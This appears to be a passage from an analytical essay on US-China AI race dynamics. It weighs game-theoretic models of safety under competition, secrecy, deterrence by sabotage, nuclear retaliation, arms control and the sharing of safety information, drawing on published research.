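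The two effects may also arrive at different times. In the earlier example without feedback, halving the catch-up rate widens a 4-month gap to 6.5 months after two years and eventually to 8. If D grows in proportion to the gap but enmity doubles on the day the programme closes, safety immediately drops from 0.4 to 0.2 and recovers to only about 0.33 after two years. If AGI arrived within those two years, closure would have made it more dangerous.

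The formula gives a more favourable result for a merger of domestic laboratories. Suppose the best American laboratory is 0.05 ahead of an American competitor, with e = 0.5 between them, and 0.2 ahead of a Chinese one, with e = 1. The American competitor limits the leader to s = 0.1. If the two American laboratories merge, the Chinese laboratory becomes the nearest rival, and the leader can raise s to 0.2. This supports Aschenbrenner's worry about competing American firms, although a government could also remove the domestic pressure by setting the same safety rules for both American laboratories.

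A leader could instead try to reduce enmity by promising to share the gains. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds such a promise to the model by having companies pledge part of any enormous profits to good causes. If the winner gives away half the prize, and its rivals value the donation as much as winning, a rival with e = 1 behaves as if e were 0.5. With D = 0.2, the leader's safety then rises from 0.2 to 0.4. A state could similarly offer to share AI services or income with its rivals, but they would have to believe the offer, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that the winner might become powerful enough to break its word.

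A real state has no single value of e. Its generals, economic officials and company executives would mind a rival's success to different degrees, and they disagree about how likely a disaster is. Under a closed programme fewer people would make the decision, so its risks would depend more on their views. The values in the table therefore can't be used as forecasts. The direction of the result is more reliable, because most people who want to win will take more risks when a rival is close than when it is far behind. The model also counts only the winner's precautions and leaves out attacks by a losing state before the race ends.

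### What the teams know about each other

The formula D/e assumes that each team knows the other's capability, which secrecy is supposed to prevent. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know neither team's. Each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and µ. When µ is large, capability matters more relative to skipping precautions.

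If neither of two teams knows anything, each expects to win half the time. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth se to it. The cut also costs the team ε whenever it wins, which happens half the time. Setting se/µ equal to 1/2 gives

s = µ/(2e), up to a maximum of 1

A team that knows only its own capability x chooses a safety level s = x/(1 + e), up to the same maximum. Strong teams can be careful because they will probably win anyway, while weak teams cut safety to improve their chances. The race is dangerous only if both teams are weak, since a weak team would lose to a strong one. When both capabilities are public, even two very strong teams will take risks if their capabilities are close.

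The chances of disaster for two teams, averaged over all the capabilities they might have, are:

| What each team knows | µ = 1, e = 0.5 | µ = 1, e = 1 | µ = 2, e = 0.5 | µ = 2, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 56% | 67% | 19% | 33% |
| Both capabilities | 42% | 67% | 23% | 42% |

Complete ignorance is never worse than the other conditions. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to that state because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Today's developers test their models constantly, so a closed programme would at best move the race from the bottom row of the table to the middle row.

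That move alone raises the risk from 42 to 56 per cent if µ = 1 and e = 0.5, and lowers it from 23 to 19 per cent if µ = 2. If closure also raises enmity to 1, the risk rises in both cases, to 67 and 33 per cent respectively. These averages leave out any widening of the lead, which is the main aim of a closed programme.

The objection that states are not single players is stronger here. A laboratory may know how good its private models are while the ministers who set its deadlines do not, especially if its reports understate its progress, as METR found Anthropic's risk report did. One side may also know more about its rival than the rival knows about it, as when Soviet spies reported on the American bomb while American analysts misjudged the Soviet one. Neither the middle row nor the bottom row covers this case.

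### When publicity makes a race safer

In the original model the higher score always wins, however small the difference. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. If a team's score is higher than its rival's by k, then

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × k))

The number m measures how decisive a small difference is. With k = 0.2, the better team wins 55 per cent of the time at m = 1, 77 per cent at m = 6 and 98 per cent at m = 20.

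A higher m usually makes the race more dangerous, because dropping a precaution then raises a team's chance of winning by more. The value of m also determines whether secrecy makes the race safer. When states learn each other's capabilities, they may find that they are far apart and relax, or that they are close and cut safety sharply. If m is low, luck matters a lot and cutting safety gains little even in a close race, so on average publicity makes the race safer. If m is high, small differences decide the outcome, and the added danger in close races outweighs the added safety in uneven ones, so publicity makes the race more dangerous on average. In one example with high enmity (e = 0.9), publicity switches from reducing the danger to increasing it at m = 6.

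Emery-Xu and colleagues expect m to be high when a new technology is the next version of an existing one, and low when developers have to search for an idea that works. Secrecy about a close race may therefore reduce the risk if AGI requires only larger training runs with known methods, while openness about capabilities is more likely to help if AGI needs a new idea. Officials and researchers within one country disagree about whether it does, so a state would not act on a single value of m.

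They illustrate the result with four historical races:

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities hidden | South African nuclear weapons, lower risk | Soviet and American missiles, higher risk |
| Capabilities public | Early space race, higher risk | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, lower risk |

After Sputnik, the United States gave its delayed satellite project priority and launched a satellite less than four months later. South Africa hid its nuclear weapons, so its progress did not prompt rivals to build their own. These cases fit the theory but do not test it, because Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to illustrate it. South Africa also had no neighbour able to race it, and states in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had other reasons for restraint, including access to civilian nuclear technology.

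An extension to the model also counts the loser's precautions, since a state can cause a disaster while testing a system that never wins the race. Both sides then take fewer precautions, because each bears the full burden of its own while its rival shares the benefit. When neither side knows its capability and enmity is 1, safety can fall by half if the loser's precautions count as much as the winner's. A leader that worries about accidents in its rival's laboratories therefore has a reason to help the rival work safely, even though it wants to stay ahead.

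Bostrom (2017) argues in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* that openness about safety measures and goals is plausibly good, but that openness about source code, science and possibly capability could narrow the gap between competitors around the time advanced AI arrives. The winner might then be unable to use any safety method that causes a delay or limits performance. For instance, adopting a safety method that takes 6 months would erase a 4-month lead but not an 8-month one.

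This is a strong argument for keeping some methods secret, but it holds only if the leader spends its extra time on safety. In a model, the leader does this automatically because its payoffs include the harm from a disaster. A real programme might use the extra months to get further ahead, especially if its managers thought the existing precautions were good enough.

A bigger lead can also be dangerous if the follower is hostile enough. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models states that can deploy a technology before they know how to control its risks. With moderate hostility, or a weak follower, the follower waits unless it catches up. But according to Emery-Xu and colleagues, an earlier version of this work found that a larger gap lowers the risk when hostility is low and raises it when hostility is high. A state that gains nothing from its rival's success has little reason to hold back a risky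 system. Closing a national programme could both widen the gap and increase hostility.

*The IAEA Solution* explores a bargain in which the follower gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Some of these pacts can hold without outside enforcement, because both sides do better by keeping them than by breaking them. A programme that shared nothing abroad could not make this offer. One that shared selectively could, but the state would have to be able to keep its side after a change of government. The paper's model assumes it can, because the two players are permanent.

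### An experiment with human players

People do not always play as game theory predicts. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July, paired online participants and asked each to play a company in a technology race. In every round both players chose between Safe and Unsafe development, under these rules:

- Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half, and Unsafe also paid more in each round.
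- After the fifth round, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last.
- The player with more steps won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.
- A winner could suffer a setback and lose all its earnings from the race. The probability was the share of rounds in which it had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

The main analysis covers 338 people, 44 per cent of them from South Africa and 11 per cent from Poland.

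| Maximum risk of a setback | Players | Unsafe choices after the first round |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% |

Players did not choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, although Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted before collecting any data that they would. Players' attitudes to risk, measured with a choice of gambles, did not predict their behaviour either.

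The rules may explain why the higher maximum risk changed so little. In a race of nine rounds, a player who chose Unsafe once against a rival who never did would finish half a step ahead. Even with the maximum at 90 per cent, that player would face only a 10 per cent risk of a setback and could expect about 99 units, compared with 59 each if both players always chose Safe.

The finding in the title, that falling behind drives unsafe choices, is weak and came from a later exploratory analysis. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each step a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This estimate is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant when players' first choices are excluded (p = 0.113). In simpler models that assume race position has the same effect regardless of earlier choices, the estimate has the opposite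 sign.

The rival's previous choice mattered more. After a rival chose Unsafe, the odds that a player would do the same were 1.8 to 2.4 times as high as after a Safe choice. But in the analysis planned beforehand, which gives each pair its own average level of risk-taking, the ratio was only 1.3 and narrowly missed statistical significance. Some of the apparent copying may therefore come from differences between cautious and aggressive pairs.

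Each participant acted alone and knew the payoffs, so the experiment cannot answer the objection that states are not single actors and do not know their payoffs. A committee might restrain an official who wanted to match a rival's risk-taking, or push a cautious official to match it. The setback in the experiment also harmed only the winner, whereas an AI disaster could harm everyone. The experiment did not test secrecy, because players always saw each other's progress and previous choices. People who cannot see a rival's choices cannot copy them, but they may assume that the rival is taking risks.

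### The choice to accelerate

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), uses a simpler model in which two countries decide only whether to accelerate development, each without knowing the other's choice. Exactly one country gets AGI first and receives A, and the other receives B. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. Any acceleration lowers both countries' payoffs by c, because it makes a catastrophe more likely.

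Accelerating alone therefore raises a country's expected gain, before the cost, by

R = (0.5 − x)(A − B)

If A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.3, then R = 16. The expected payoffs to one country are:

| The country's choice and its rival's | c = 10 | c = 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither accelerates | 60 | 60 |
| Only this country accelerates | 66 | 51 |
| Only the rival accelerates | 34 | 19 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 35 |

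When c is 10, each country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, so both end up with 50 when they could have had 60 by developing normally. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it arises whenever R is larger than c. When c is 25, each country does better by developing normally if its rival does, and by accelerating if its rival accelerates. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game, in which restraint is stable if both sides expect it.

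Exclusion makes restraint harder because it reduces what the loser receives. If the winner withholds the benefits of AGI, so that B falls from 20 to 0, R rises from 16 to 20. With c = 18, this turns a coordination game into a prisoner's dilemma.

Secrecy makes it harder for each side to trust that the other is holding back. Under RAND's payoffs, a country will hold back only if it thinks the chance that its rival is doing the same is greater than R/c. At c = 25, that threshold is 64 per cent when B = 20 and rises to 80 per cent when B = 0. An excluded rival would therefore need more confidence in the other side while being able to see less of what it was doing.

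A secure lead could reduce the temptation. The countries in RAND's model start level, but the same reasoning applies to unequal countries if R is A − B multiplied by the increase in a country's chance of being first. If one country is so far ahead that acceleration changes its chances by 10 percentage points instead of 20, R falls from 16 to 8. Restraint would then be stable even at c = 10. Supporters of a closed programme can fairly claim this benefit if the rival also knows it is too far behind to change the result.

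Abraham and colleagues list many simplifications, including the assumption that both countries have the same information and judge the risks alike. If they judge the risks differently, the less worried country decides the outcome. Suppose American officials put c at 10 and Chinese officials put it at 25. The United States accelerates whatever China does, and China, seeing or expecting this, accelerates too. The same happens if the estimates are reversed.

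The report also assumes that national leaders set priorities and companies follow them. This poorly describes the United States in 2026, where companies mostly choose their own pace. A closed programme would make the country more like the single player in the model. A president could then slow development down, but fewer independent developers would be able to refuse if the president wanted to race.

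In RAND's repeated version, countries choose again each round until AGI arrives, and receive smaller returns from ordinary progress in the meantime. Let p be the probability that AGI does not arrive in a given round, C the return when neither accelerates, and F the return to a country that accelerates alone. If countries commit to one course, mutual restraint is stable when

((1 − p)/p) × (R − c) < C − F

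With R = 16 and c = 10, restraint at p = 0.9 requires normal development to return at least 0.67 more per round than accelerating alone. At p = 0.5, it must return at least 6 more. Restraint therefore gets harder as AGI seems nearer, and officials who expect AGI at different times will disagree about whether to hold back.

Countries can do better if each threatens to accelerate permanently once the other does, but the threat works only if each can tell when the other has accelerated. Satellite photographs of data centres would not be enough, so a closed programme that wanted mutual restraint would have to let its rival check how it used its chips, perhaps through inspections that kept its weights and training methods secret.

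## Turning a lead into a decisive advantage while rivals respond

A state that won the race to AGI would still need to turn its AI system into weapons, production or threats that other states could not resist. Theoretical models of the race omit this step, so the winner gets its prize as soon as it finishes.

Suppose the leader is 7 months ahead and needs 24 months to put a new weapon into service. The rival reaches the leader's original level of AI after 7 months and, working at the same speed, has the weapon after 31 months. Only the leader has the weapon for 7 months, but by the time it enters service, the rival has had 17 months to prepare a defence using AI as good as the leader had at the start. To surprise a rival that has no comparable AI, the leader would have to finish in under 7 months.

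### How quickly a model becomes power

Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to speed up every stage, with AI systems taking over research in every field, including weapons, and directing human workers in factories until robots can replace them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a similar forecast by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think continued growth in AI would probably bring a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. At that pace, a 7-month lead would equal almost six years of ordinary progress. An army with equipment six years out of date is at a disadvantage but can usually still fight. A lead of months would decide a war only if progress were much faster than this, or if it produced an entirely new kind of weapon.

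James Fearon, a political scientist, doubts that factories and armies would keep up with the research. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection, he considers a brilliant AI design for a swarm of drones. Someone still has to build the factories and make thousands of small decisions that people and departments disagree about. The armed forces then have to learn to use the drones. Fearon does not estimate how long this would take, but past cases give a rough idea.

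| Stage | Past case | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Designing and testing a new kind of weapon | Atomic bomb, from the army taking charge to the first test | 3 years |
| Building a large site | One-gigawatt data centre | 2 years |
| Supplying a very large site with electricity | Power station of more than 3 gigawatts | 5 years |
| Contract to first combat-ready squadron | F-35 fighter | Nearly 14 years |
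| Mass production of a simple weapon in wartime | Ukraine's drones, from thousands a year to more than a million | 2 years |

AI would shorten some of these times more than others. Suppose a weapon would normally need six years of design, two years to build the factories and two years of testing and training. If AI makes the design work 20 times as fast and the rest twice as fast, the weapon is ready after 2.3 years, two of them spent on factories, testing and training. To finish within 7 months, the leader would have to do those last two stages about 14 times as fast as normal. Aschenbrenner's robots might eventually manage that, but building them would also take time.

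Cyberattacks avoid most of this delay, because a government could use a new model against a rival's networks as soon as training ended. Fearon accepts that a state could gain a great deal in a conventional war, at least for a while, if it alone could detect every intrusion into its own systems and disable the enemy's communications. China might use such an advantage against American forces around Taiwan. But the damage would probably be temporary, so the attacker would have to achieve something more lasting before the victim repaired its systems.

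It is also unclear how large a lead must be to be decisive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, imagine numbering successive levels of AI capability. Supporters of a race seem to assume that AI at some level will dominate any AI one level below it, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a state might need AI at level 30 while its rival was still at level 15. A rival only months behind would then be safe unless AI-run research greatly widened the gap.

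### Whether nuclear retaliation would still work

To be decisive, an advantage must also work against nuclear powers. North Korea's economy is tiny compared with those of the United States and China, but its nuclear weapons make invading it extremely dangerous. Fearon uses this example to argue that even enormous economic growth from AGI would not let a country conquer a nuclear-armed rival. A nuclear state that is losing on the battlefield can still destroy its opponent's cities, which before 1945 required defeating the army defending them first.

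To escape this threat, the leader would have to destroy all the rival's nuclear weapons before launch or intercept them all in flight. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could do either, by finding submarines and mobile launchers or by building much better missile defences. Fearon thinks both are unlikely. An attacker would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at almost the same moment, and could never rehearse the whole attack.

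Even very reliable strikes may fail to destroy a rival's whole arsenal. If the rival has 100 separate weapons and each strike independently has a 99 per cent chance of success, the chance of destroying them all is 0.99^100, or 37 per cent. At 99.9 per cent per strike, it is 90 per cent, which still leaves a one-in-ten chance that at least one weapon survives. Real failures would not be independent, because a single mistake about the rival's submarines could leave several untouched.

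The rival can also make the attack harder. It could add decoys, disconnect its nuclear controls from outside networks, or choose its response by tossing a coin in private, which no AI could predict without seeing the result. If submarines became easy to find at sea, China could move some to Lake Qinghai and Russia to Lake Baikal. Against a perfect missile shield, a state could smuggle small bombs into the leader's cities in advance. Some of these measures would take years, so a leader that moved fast enough might act before they were ready, but decoys and paper code books are quick and cheap.

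Rendall and colleagues object that people guessing whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. A threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. Fearon's partial answer is that there is no sensible way to discuss policy if people can assume AI has whatever powers they like. He admits he could offer no defence if AI could brainwash a country's leaders.

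Fearon's point that a first strike cannot be rehearsed is harder to dismiss. Even if a superintelligence could carry out a perfect first strike, its owners could not confirm this before risking their own cities, so they would have to trust the AI's prediction. A reckless leader might do so, and a rival that feared this might prepare its own weapons to launch at shorter notice. The argument also applies only to countries with well-hidden nuclear forces, and most countries have no nuclear weapons. The leading country could therefore gain great power over much of the world without a decisive advantage over China or Russia.

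### Matching the leader or stealing from it

A rival that learns of a closed programme could start its own, or let the leader go first and copy what works. Karl Mueller, in another chapter of the Kreps and Brundage volume, suggests that China might be content to see the United States reach AGI first if Chinese leaders expected to make better use of it. They might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private American laboratory. A closed national programme would remove that doubt, giving China one less reason to stay calm.

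Secrecy makes it harder for the rival to know when to start its own programme. If the leader hides its work well, the rival may begin late, as Stalin did. But the rival may also assume the worst and begin a crash programme even when the leader is making little progress.

Stealing the leader's work costs far less than matching its investment. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that people generally put AI companies at level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale of cybersecurity, where level 5 withstands the most determined operations of the best-equipped states. They think a few months of quick fixes are very unlikely to bring a company up to level 4 or 5. A new closed programme might therefore do its most valuable early work before it could protect that work from theft.

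Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that good security creates its own danger. A rival that can steal the leader's work can keep pace, so the programme gains little, but a rival that can't may conclude that only force will prevent its defeat. This is probably too simple, because a rival may steal enough to stay fairly close without catching up, and it can still do its own research. Even so, a government that improves its security should expect some rivals to consider sabotage more seriously.

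### Whether a programme can hide

Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be too big to keep secret. Rivals could watch its construction sites, electricity use, suppliers and researchers. The training run that Berg and Ho describe would need 7.4 gigawatts, and nearly all the electricity a data centre uses becomes heat. Putting the computers underground would hide the building but not the cooling equipment or the power lines.

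A government could instead divide the training across many sites. The same 7.4 gigawatts would supply 74 sites of 100 megawatts each, and a site of that size looks like an ordinary commercial data centre. Training across many sites is harder than training in one place, but Katzke and Futerman concede in a note that a project would be harder to detect if distributed training became practical or if better methods made the training run much smaller.

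They also assume that the largest data centres would stand out from civilian ones, but in 2026 the largest are civilian. SpaceXAI and Meta are building sites of a gigawatt or more for commercial use, and a state could take over part of one without any change visible to a satellite. A closed programme can therefore hide mainly how it uses its chips and how good its models are.

A rival deciding whether to attack can see a large and growing threat but cannot tell how close it is, which may be the worst combination.

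### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman accept the assumptions of people who want the United States to race, and then argue that the same assumptions make racing a mistake. The argument has five steps:

1. Superintelligence gives the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. For this to be true, the improvement must be so sudden that rivals cannot keep up, and it must overcome their nuclear deterrents.
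2. States are rational, put their own survival first and understand what superintelligence would do.
3. A rival therefore sees the leader's project as a threat to its existence and has good reason to attack it before it succeeds.
4. If the project survives, the state may lose control of a system stronger than any army. The sudden progress assumed in the first step also leaves the least time to learn how to control it.
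5. If the state keeps control, the few people who run the system have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as the state has over its rivals, and democracy may not survive.

Katzke and Futerman consider three reasons the attack in step 3 might not happen, and reject them all. The rival might not have noticed that superintelligence matters, but then the leader would have nobody to race against. The leader might hide its progress, which they consider unlikely. Or the rival might expect to win the race itself, but then the race would be too close to leave the leader time for safety.

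The first of these replies is weaker than the others. A government can decide to race because it expects its rival to become alarmed in two years, even if the rival is not worried today. Rendall and colleagues take the danger of war seriously, but they think policymakers will probably dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see solid evidence of it. They also find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over seemingly harmless activity. But they add that the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, and that a government might do so again if it could see a rival's AI improving itself very quickly. By this reasoning, secrecy would lower the risk of an attack as long as it kept the rival complacent.

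If Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence would survive superintelligence, step 1 of the trap is false. He concludes that there would then be much less reason to race or to attack. Mueller objects that leaders act on what they believe, so a state might attack to prevent a first strike that was never possible. American officials and executives have given rivals some reason to worry. In 2024, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority".

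### Whether states would rather hold back

If both sides see these dangers, Katzke and Futerman think they are in a trust dilemma, a coordination game in which each prefers to hold back as long as the other does. They illustrate it with these payoffs to one state:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 10 | 0 |
| State races | 2 | 1 |

Let p be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back is worth 10p on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so the state should hold back if p is more than 1/9, or about 11 per cent. With payoffs like these, inspections could make restraint sensible even if they were far from perfect.

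The result depends on the 2, the value of winning alone. If it is W, the state should hold back only if

p > 1 / (11 − W)

At W = 9, the threshold is 50 per cent. At W = 10 or more, the state does at least as well by racing whatever its rival does, and above 10 the trust dilemma becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman keep W low because they assume that states mainly want to survive and that even the winner faces war, loss of control and the end of its political system. A government would set W higher if it wanted to dominate others, thought those dangers remote, or believed Aschenbrenner's promise of a safe lead.

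Katzke and Futerman give an example of a cautious government that would race. It sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of superintelligence if it races, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence if it waits. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so racing looks half as dangerous. But this comparison leaves out the chance of an attack. If racing also carries an independent 15 per cent risk of a disastrous war, its total risk is 1 − 0.9 × 0.85, or 23.5 per cent, and waiting is better. If the chance of China building superintelligence rose to 25 per cent, racing would be better again. Officials who agreed on everything else could disagree on the policy because their estimates differed by a few percentage points, and nobody knows how to estimate these risks that precisely.

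Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a similar argument with different numbers. They start with payoffs that reflect the views of people who favour racing, then revise them twice.

| Outcome for one state | Supporters' view | After adding the risks of a race | After doubting the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Only this state races | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

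The first revision reflects several separate dangers, including preventive war, misuse of AGI and loss of control. A race would make all of them worse, and solving one would leave the rest. The second reflects their doubt that a leader could get far enough ahead to dominate anyone, given theft, sabotage and slow manufacturing.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but this is true only of strict dominance. In the last column, a state that races does as well as one that holds back if its rival holds back, and better if its rival races, so any doubt about whether the rival will hold back would favour racing. They warn against reading much into the exact numbers, and say that human extinction might be much worse than defeat, which would lower the value of racing further.

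Their better argument is that a state's choice changes what its rival does. China might, for example, be 70 per cent likely to hold back if the United States did, but only 20 per cent likely if the United States raced. Holding back would then be worth 0.7 × 3, or 2.1, to the United States, and racing would be worth 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1, or 1.4. The advantage of holding back would disappear if China's decision did not depend on America's.

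Whether China is already racing therefore matters a great deal. In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum thought there was no real race yet, because governments invested little in frontier AI, researchers moved freely between countries and many leading models had open weights. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues still saw no public sign that China was trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and they took American sales of H200 chips to China as evidence that Washington was not consistently racing either. Some of this evidence has weakened. China now restricts travel by leading AI staff and has proposed licences for exporting its largest models, and the United States has shown that it can shut every foreigner out of a model overnight. These steps fall well short of a crash programme, but the early stage of one might look like this.

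### Deterrence by sabotage

States that cannot trust each other to hold back from building superintelligence might be able to stop each other. Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former head of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) proposed this in 2025 under the name mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe it, a state that tried to build superintelligence would expect its rivals to sabotage the project covertly, then launch open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. Since every major power could do this, none would try to build superintelligence.

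MAIM appeals to a state that is behind because wrecking a project takes far fewer resources than matching it. It also makes the leader's concentration of chips a weakness, since a merged programme with one large data centre would be easier to cripple than five companies with sites in many places. Mueller lists spare capacity, including in allied countries, as one way to discourage an attack, and a programme that excluded its allies would have less spare capacity.

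MAIM has several weaknesses. Cyberattacks might not do enough damage. Even states at war have rarely achieved much with them, and a well-defended project could use its own AI to find and repair its faults. If sabotage stopped working, the threat would depend on missiles alone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that destroying data centres would stop progress for good, because better methods and chips would keep reducing the size of the site a project needs.

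Retaliation in kind might not deter an attacker either. A state that is behind would willingly give up its own data centres if the leader lost better ones, so Mueller thinks the leader would have to threaten something worse. That threat may be hard to believe after a limited attack, and harder still if nobody can prove who was responsible, since a failed power supply or a corrupted training run can look like an accident.

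Everyone would also have to agree on what was forbidden. The line is clear under nuclear deterrence because both sides know that a nuclear attack would bring retaliation. But an AI project moves towards superintelligence gradually, and its rivals may disagree about which training run crosses the line. A government could therefore cross it without knowing it was close.

Secrecy makes this much worse. Say that in a given year there is a 5 per cent chance that a closed programme is making a dash for superintelligence. Foreign intelligence would raise the alarm in 80 per cent of real dashes, but also in 20 per cent of ordinary years. The chance that an alarm is correct is then

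(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2) = 17 per cent

Five out of six attacks that followed such an alarm would hit a project doing nothing unusual, and one dash in five would raise no alarm. The figures are invented, but whenever dashes are rare, even fairly good intelligence produces mostly false alarms. A programme that wanted to avoid an attack would need a way to show that it was not making a dash.

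### Bargaining from behind a wall

The rival's last option is to negotiate an agreement. Katzke and Futerman are hopeful about agreements that cover only superintelligence. They rely on research by the political scientists Andrew Coe, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe into why arms control is rare. Inspectors have to see enough to confirm that a state is complying, but if they see too much, they learn military secrets. Agreements work best when a weapon is easy to tell apart from civilian technology and is not used throughout the economy. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project meets both conditions.

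Vaynman and Volpe themselves are more pessimistic about AI in general. Their chapter in the Kreps and Brundage volume places it in a "dead zone" for arms control, because its military and civilian uses are often identical and inspectors would have to look deep into a country's economy. They suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military AI recognisable, for example through separate hardware. The cartel would reward member companies with access to government contracts and profitable markets.

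A closed programme might help with the first of these problems, since a secret government site with no customers is easier to tell apart from civilian AI than a company that sells to everyone. But the programme's owners would have more to lose from an inspection. Exclusion also gives them less to offer other countries. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher and another contributor, wants countries that meet common safety standards to get early access to some of the benefits of AI, and those that do not to face trade sanctions. A state that had promised to share nothing could use only the sanctions.

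Aschenbrenner would have the United States negotiate after it has gained a healthy lead. He argues that it could then use some of its lead time for safety and set up an international regime on its own terms. Rendall and colleagues point out that this plan assumes China would let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking, and would then give in to pressure or be easy to defeat. It also assumes that the American government would want the safety regime once it no longer needed anyone's agreement.

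### Whether a slow approach is more dangerous

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, argues in the RAND collection that the long period before AGI is more dangerous than its arrival, whereas most critics of a race want countries to slow down. During that period, governments know that powerful AI is coming but cannot tell what their rivals can do or what they would tolerate. Each treats the other's defensive steps as threats and responds to them. She compares this period to the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

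Kreps favours developing AGI quickly while letting rivals see the progress. Developers would publish test results and the scale of their training runs but could keep their designs and data private. Once AGI arrived, governments could use it to simulate a crisis and see how the other side might interpret their actions, which should reduce misunderstandings. Her argument for speed therefore doesn't support a closed programme. She sees AGI as shared infrastructure and warns against treating it as a secret weapon for whoever builds it first.

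She recognises that a state may suffer if it opens up while its rival stays hidden. Her timing is also open to question. She expects AGI in 15 to 30 years, while Brundage predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. If he is even roughly right, the ambiguous period will be short whatever governments do, and hurrying would save little time. Brundage thinks the hurry itself is the danger, because developers in a close race cut corners and governments have no time to agree on rules.

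If an ambiguous approach to AGI carries a 1 per cent risk of a major war each year, the total risk over 15 years is 14 per cent. Reaching AGI in three years would be safer as long as hurrying did not raise the yearly risk above about 5 per cent. This calculation counts only the risk before AGI and assumes, as Kreps does, that the uncertainty ends when AGI arrives.

Her own example gives reason to doubt that assumption. The crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba all came after the atomic bomb was built, and the missile gap was a mistaken belief about weapons that both sides already knew how to build. Satellite photographs corrected that mistake, but faster progress towards AGI would not give governments similar evidence unless the developers also let their rivals see what they had.

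## What reduced information sharing does to AI safety

A closed programme would probably hide how its models behave in tests, what goes wrong and how its staff try to prevent accidents, as well as its weights and training methods. A rival could use some of this information to catch up and some to avoid a disaster, so the effect on safety depends on what the government withholds.

### Four kinds of information

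| Information | Who loses when it stops | Who gains protection |
|---|---|---|
| Safety methods | Other developers, and anyone their AI could harm | The leader, if the method also improves performance |
| Test results | Governments and customers trying to judge the danger | The developer, and the public if the tests contain weapons knowledge |
| Incident reports | Victims, and developers with the same fault | The developer's reputation, and people still open to the same attack |
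| Knowledge that helps build dangerous AI | Outside researchers and weaker competitors | Anyone whom criminals or careless developers could harm |

A leading country that fears accidents in a rival's laboratory has a reason to share safety methods, but some of these methods would also make the rival's models more useful. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers.

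Suppose the leader has a 70 per cent chance of finishing first and would then run a 10 per cent risk of disaster, while its rival, China, would run a 20 per cent risk if it won. The overall risk is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 20, or 13 per cent. If the leader shares a method that halves China's risk but raises China's chance of winning to 40 per cent, the overall risk falls to 10 per cent. A government that considers a safe Chinese victory as bad as a disaster would still refuse to share, because sharing raises the chance of one or the other from 37 to 46 per cent.

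Without test results, other governments have to guess what a model can do, and they may assume the worst. But publishing a test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon may reveal details that a weapon-maker would want. A developer can publish the conclusion and withhold the questions, but readers then have to trust the developer.

Incident reports let other developers check their own systems for the same fault. If five laboratories use tests with the same weakness and don't share their findings, each may fix it only after an accident of its own. Too much detail could help someone repeat an attack, so there is good reason to delay publishing the details, but little reason to hide that the incident happened.

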